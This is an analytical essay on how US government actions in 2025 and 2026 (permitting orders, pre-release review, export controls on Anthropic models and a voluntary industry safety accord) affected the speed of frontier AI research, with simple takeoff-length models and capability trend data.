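Executives have talked openly about nationalisation, especially since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* collects several remarks from that March. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, predicted that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it took people's office jobs while refusing to help the military. Elon Musk replied that this was a good point. Sam Altman said he had long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory".

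None of them said the threat was a reason to finish sooner. Karp used his warning to argue for cooperating with the military, and Altman did not present a government project as something to escape. Their remarks suggest that at least some executives think the chance of nationalisation is above zero, which is all the derivation requires. But they may think it possible one day without expecting it during takeoff.

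There is no publicly documented case of an AI developer speeding up its research because it feared a government takeover. This is fairly weak evidence that it does not happen. Companies already have commercial reasons to go as fast as they can, so the effect of another reason would be hard to detect, and a company that sped up for fear of a takeover would be unwise to say so.

The European Union's AI Act provides a small test of whether companies hurry to avoid ordinary rules. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then had until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late to qualify for the longer deadline. The duties were fairly light, and the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, so OpenAI had little to gain from an earlier release. Still, a company eager to avoid the rules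 would probably have launched a week sooner.

Some evidence suggests that developers slow down instead. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them, found that worry about emerging regulation may stop or slow development. An organisation might decide that a product would fall into a high-risk category and not be worth the paperwork, or it might avoid building in regions with strict rules. The study covers AI systems of every kind, so its findings may not carry over to a frontier developer that expects to transform the economy, which has little in common with a hospital that cancels a diagnostic tool. Still, the findings suggest that the threat of a rule can lower a project's expected reward so much that nobody begins it.

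There is no publicly documented case of a developer hiding a model's abilities from officials to avoid losing control of the company. But successful concealment would leave no public record, and Barnett warns that without better reporting, a company could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk and protects whistleblowers. Barnett lists outside audits and permanent on-site inspectors as further options.

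Some people openly argue that their country should develop AI faster now because international limits may come later. Abiri describes a view, common among American officials and companies, that the United States should reach the frontier first and lock in its lead before international norms or treaties can erode it. Its supporters want to keep domestic regulation to a minimum in the meantime. Abiri opposes this view and does not measure whether it has changed anyone's research speed.

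### Keeping the state out by other means

Developers that fear intervention can restrain themselves instead of hurrying, or ask for moderate rules in the hope of avoiding severe ones. Anthropic perhaps had the best reason to fear compulsion, because the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against it. By the end of that year, the company was delaying training of its next model, and Amodei had asked for a federal law that would slow Anthropic along with its rivals. This is only one case, and Amodei gives safety as the reason for the delay.

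Companies can also jointly restrain themselves. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal controls and outside audits but accepting no limit on speed. According to Gan, the text also says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Casey Newton, co-host of the technology podcast Hard Fork, had suggested in March that an agreement between OpenAI and the government could relieve pressure on the whole industry if other companies joined.

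Research on pollution suggests that the threat of regulation can lead companies to show restraint. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett compared American states' releases of toxic chemicals between 1988 and 1992. Companies cut their emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and where stricter laws were therefore more likely. The threat of new laws might not explain the whole difference, because environmentally minded communities may also influence companies in other ways.

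Restraint is harder to maintain when the state would punish a whole industry for its average behaviour. With three developers, one company's extra percentage point of research compute raises the industry average by only a third of a point. For the threat to slow anyone down, each one-point rise in that average would have to increase the monthly chance of a state takeover by about 1.9 percent of its current level, instead of 0.6 percent. An agreement that binds all the companies solves this problem, and so does an official who acts only against the offender.

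Companies can also try to lower the chance of intervention directly. Barnett expects AI developers to lobby against restraint, as they have lobbied against earlier regulation. Bostrom says arms makers protect themselves by hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. He suggests stronger protections for AI companies. For example, governments could promise in laws or treaties not to nationalise them, and the companies could place data centres abroad and sell shares widely so that influential people have a stake in their independence.

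Such protections would weaken the anticipation effect by lowering m, but they would also make it harder for a government to step in if takeoff went badly. A promise modeled on the Safe Harbor agreements might restrict the government less. It could guarantee that owners would keep their companies as long as they accepted inspectors and obeyed limits on research, and the government could still take over companies whose owners refused.

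## What have interventions done to the pace so far?

Between July 2025 and December 2026, the US government tried to speed up the construction of data centres, arranged to see new AI models before their release, and forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. None of these measures capped research. The forced withdrawal came closest to slowing research, because the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff, but it lasted only 18 days.

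All of these interventions happened before takeoff. No company is publicly known to have an Automated Coder, and human engineers still direct much of the work at the leading developers. The interventions could therefore affect when takeoff starts, or how many chips developers have at that point. They could affect the pace of takeoff only if they, or similar rules, are still in force then.

| Measure | What it touched | Possible effect on the pace of research |
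|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and federal land for data centres (from July 2025) | Compute | Faster, once the sites are running |
| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | Compute for government science | Very small |
| Early government access to new models (June 2026) | Information and release | None directly |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models (June 2026) | Release, and research by foreign staff | A loss of days |
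| Limited first release of GPT-5.6 (mid-2026) | Release | None, or slightly faster |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Information | None directly |
| Local votes against data centres (November 2026) | Compute | Slower, if companies cannot build elsewhere |

### Support for AI in 2025

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes as a strategy to accelerate private innovation and build critical infrastructure. On the same day, the president ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. In December he signed an order against state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says these laws create an "inconsistent and costly compliance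 regime". Most state rules for frontier developers cover reporting and disclosure, so removing them would free up little research effort.

The Genesis Mission, which the president launched in November 2025, directs the Energy Department and the science agencies to adopt AI, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025). Officials met 24 technology companies about it that December. The companies stayed separate and kept control of their own research, so the Mission is less of a state project than it sounds.

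The government's own computers are also small by industry standards. The largest AI machine the Energy Department had announced by then, for Argonne National Laboratory, would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Those would provide roughly 1 percent of the computing power that Berg and Ho expected from American AI chips by the end of 2027. If a project already had all of those American chips, adding 1 percent to its computing power would raise its pace by half a percent and shorten an 18-month takeoff by about two days.

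### Early access for the government

On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order on access to new frontier models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?*, the order set up a voluntary 30-day pre-release review of certain systems. The details are confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

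Like other limits on release, the review doesn't stop a developer's own researchers from using the model, so M stays at 1. The order could still affect takeoff because officials would learn about new capabilities earlier and have longer to decide whether to act.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger tool when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that officials had learned of a way to bypass those safeguards. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that they had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow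 and that other companies' public models could find the same weaknesses.

The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no way to check its customers' citizenship, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it affected research. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said it was plausibly "the first regulation on recursive self-improvement", though an accidental one, in a post that the newsletter thezvi quotes. The ban worked somewhat like the waiting period Amodei later proposed, but it applied to people by nationality and began without warning.

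No public account describes how Anthropic's research went during those weeks. The company's statement covers customers and foreign staff, but not whether its American researchers kept using the models. The loss was probably small either way. If the new models made research 50 percent faster than the old ones did, and half the researchers were foreign nationals, eighteen days without the models would have set research back by three days, or by six if nobody at the company could use them.

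The government relaxed the controls on 26 June, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. Four days later it lifted them altogether. The letter lifting the controls, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also removed the licence requirement for any "deemed export", which means sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases, according to 9to5Mac.

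A longer ban could have slowed research considerably. If a rule of this kind lasted throughout takeoff and cut a developer's research productivity by 25 percent, takeoff would last 21.4 months instead of 18. Kahn also reports that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, warned that the order would drive Chinese-born researchers home and make investors doubt American AI companies. Investors, at least, did not stay doubtful for long. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November.

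Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). This restricted customers but not OpenAI's researchers, and it might even have helped the researchers by freeing compute. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its compute from customers to research for one month, it would have gained about three days of progress. We don't know publicly whether it did, and it could just as well have used the chips to serve its older models.

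Lawfare argued in October that the administration had created a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims one. Such a system would have little effect on takeoff speed unless officials also restricted how companies use models internally, as they did for Anthropic's foreign staff.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the government returned to voluntary measures. At the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

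The Accord has four layers: internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold its first board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work.

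Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because it lets every developer choose its research share. Each month of delay must still meet the same 8.3 percent threshold.

However, the audits might lead companies to do more safety research. In Gan's model, racing developers respond to more safety research by speeding up, as in the earlier example of a 25 percent safety share. The table compares that example with a smaller increase and with a common rule. Its takeoff lengths come from the working formula.

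| Compute for safety research | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe | Same safety share under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 50% | 18.0 | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 17.1 | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 15.8 | 53.6% | 4.1% |

At a safety share of 25 percent, the risk falls by more than 21 percentage points. That would be a large benefit from a voluntary agreement, even though takeoff gets shorter.

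Audits could also make each hour of safety research more useful. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers did not react, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In Gan's model, developers react by raising their research share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent and takeoff lasts about 16.9 months.

The real speed-up would probably be smaller, because companies need revenue from customers. The model also leaves out auditors and boards, and Gan says it can't be used to judge how well they would work. A board committee that read an alarming audit might stop research for a month. If all three developers did this at month 15, takeoff would end nearly four weeks late, but if only one did, its rivals would still finish on time.

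### Groundwork for verification

Supporters of pacing can defend the Accord as preparation, because a government cannot enforce a limit on pace until someone independent can see what the companies are doing. Amodei's September plan follows this order, with evaluators inside the companies first, then government limits on pace, then coordination with China. He wrote in November that the Accord had advocated industry-wide steps similar to the first.

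History offers some support for starting with a voluntary step. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older checks on powerful people and organisations, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for example, began as an agreement among banks and only later became binding by statute. But the mechanisms people still remember will include few voluntary promises that failed, so we can't tell from them how often a first step leads to a second.

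The Accord's auditors would also have to learn a different job, because their task is to monitor model safety, while nearly every pacing rule depends on knowing how a company divides its compute. An auditor who can test a finished model may not have access to the records of which jobs ran on which chips. If the January standards covered those records, the Accord would be much more useful for pacing without requiring any company to slow down.

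Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the authority to stop a system as "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. The Accord does not yet meet this standard, and none of the December and January deadlines requires such a test.

Competition law may limit how far the companies can go by themselves. Gan notes that their promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, even though it covers only safety controls. An agreement among competitors to restrict research would probably raise more concerns. A law restricting research would avoid much of this problem, but writing only the Accord's four layers into law would still leave each company free to choose its speed.

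### Power, permits and local votes

Measures that change the supply of chips could affect takeoff speed more directly than the Accord, but they act slowly. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, so projects that began after the July 2025 permitting order would open between mid-2026 and mid-2028. Officials have added more support since that order. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked federal regulators to write rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid faster, and the president backed more data centres on the day of the Accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

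On 3 November 2026, 10 states had 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so slowing AI research was not their main aim. A faster federal permit does not override a town's zoning rules, but a company that loses a vote can often build somewhere else.

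The takeoff formula can show how much the growth of compute matters. If compute doubles every D months instead of every six, and developers start takeoff with the same number of chips, the formula becomes:

T = 2D × log₂(1 + 10.97/D) months

| Compute doubles every | Length of takeoff (months) |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.2 |
| 5 months | 16.8 |
| 6 months (baseline) | 18.0 |
| 8 months | 19.9 |
| 12 months | 22.5 |
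| Never (no new chips) | 31.7 |

Federal support would have to raise the growth of compute from fourfold to more than fivefold a year to shorten takeoff by a little over a month. Local opposition would lengthen takeoff by four and a half months only if it halved the growth rate. Opposition could also leave developers with fewer chips when takeoff begins. If they started with 10% fewer chips but growth continued as usual, takeoff would last 18.6 months.

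These effects are modest because an 18-month takeoff relies heavily on chips that developers already have. They would be larger in a slower takeoff, because more of its compute has yet to be built. Votes in 2026 could also delay the start of takeoff, since developers need compute to reach the Automated Coder.

### Measured progress in 2026

AI capabilities kept improving quickly throughout these interventions. METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

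The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also rose in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous best, according to Epoch AI. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this gain equaled more than four months of progress at that rate.

Developers disagree about whether their own research is accelerating. In October, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up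 from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, but an outside assessment by METR also found acceleration.

This is good evidence that the measures of 2025 and 2026 did not halt progress, but poor evidence about smaller effects. If every developer had stopped all research for 18 days, a time horizon that would have reached 27 hours would have reached 24 instead. METR's estimates are not nearly precise enough to show that difference. In 2025, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two and a quarter hours, with a range from about one hour to four and a half. The same 18-day stop would have made a difference of less than one point on the Epoch index.

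Only a large intervention would be noticeable. If developers had worked at half their usual pace for six months, the time horizon would have ended at about 15 hours instead of 27, and the index would have ended about 3.5 points lower. Analysts might notice a gap that large, but they would still have to show that policy caused it.

### Why the trend cannot isolate policy

To measure the effect of a policy, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. In their stem-cell study, Furman and colleagues could compare American scientists with foreign ones, and stem-cell research with another young field. Frontier AI has no such comparison group. Nearly all the leading developers are American and were subject to the same orders and Accord. Chinese developers were not, but they learn so much from American models that a slowdown in the United States would slow them too.

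The June withdrawal came closest to an experiment, because at first it affected Anthropic and not OpenAI. But comparing the companies' progress before and after would be a weak test of its effect. Within weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit a release. The companies also train and release models on different schedules, and Anthropic got its models back before most research projects could show a result.

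Between June and November, developers installed more chips, gave AI systems a larger role in research and released several new models. Any of these changes could hide a small slowdown from policy, or make a supportive policy look more effective than it was. Companies may also have changed their plans because they expected further rules, in which case part of a policy's effect came before its official date.

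Rules can take a long time to produce visible results. A model that a company releases in November reflects chips it ordered and research it did long before. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 cannot affect the scores of models already public in December. The permitting order may take years to affect the supply of chips, and the votes of November 2026 will take at least as long.

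Capability scores also mix the effects of research, compute and the decision to release a model. The speed multiplier in the takeoff formula is only about the pace of research at a given capability, which no public benchmark measures. Regular audited reports on compute would be more informative, because they could show a change in the share of compute a company uses for research within weeks of a new rule, long before the resulting models reached the public.
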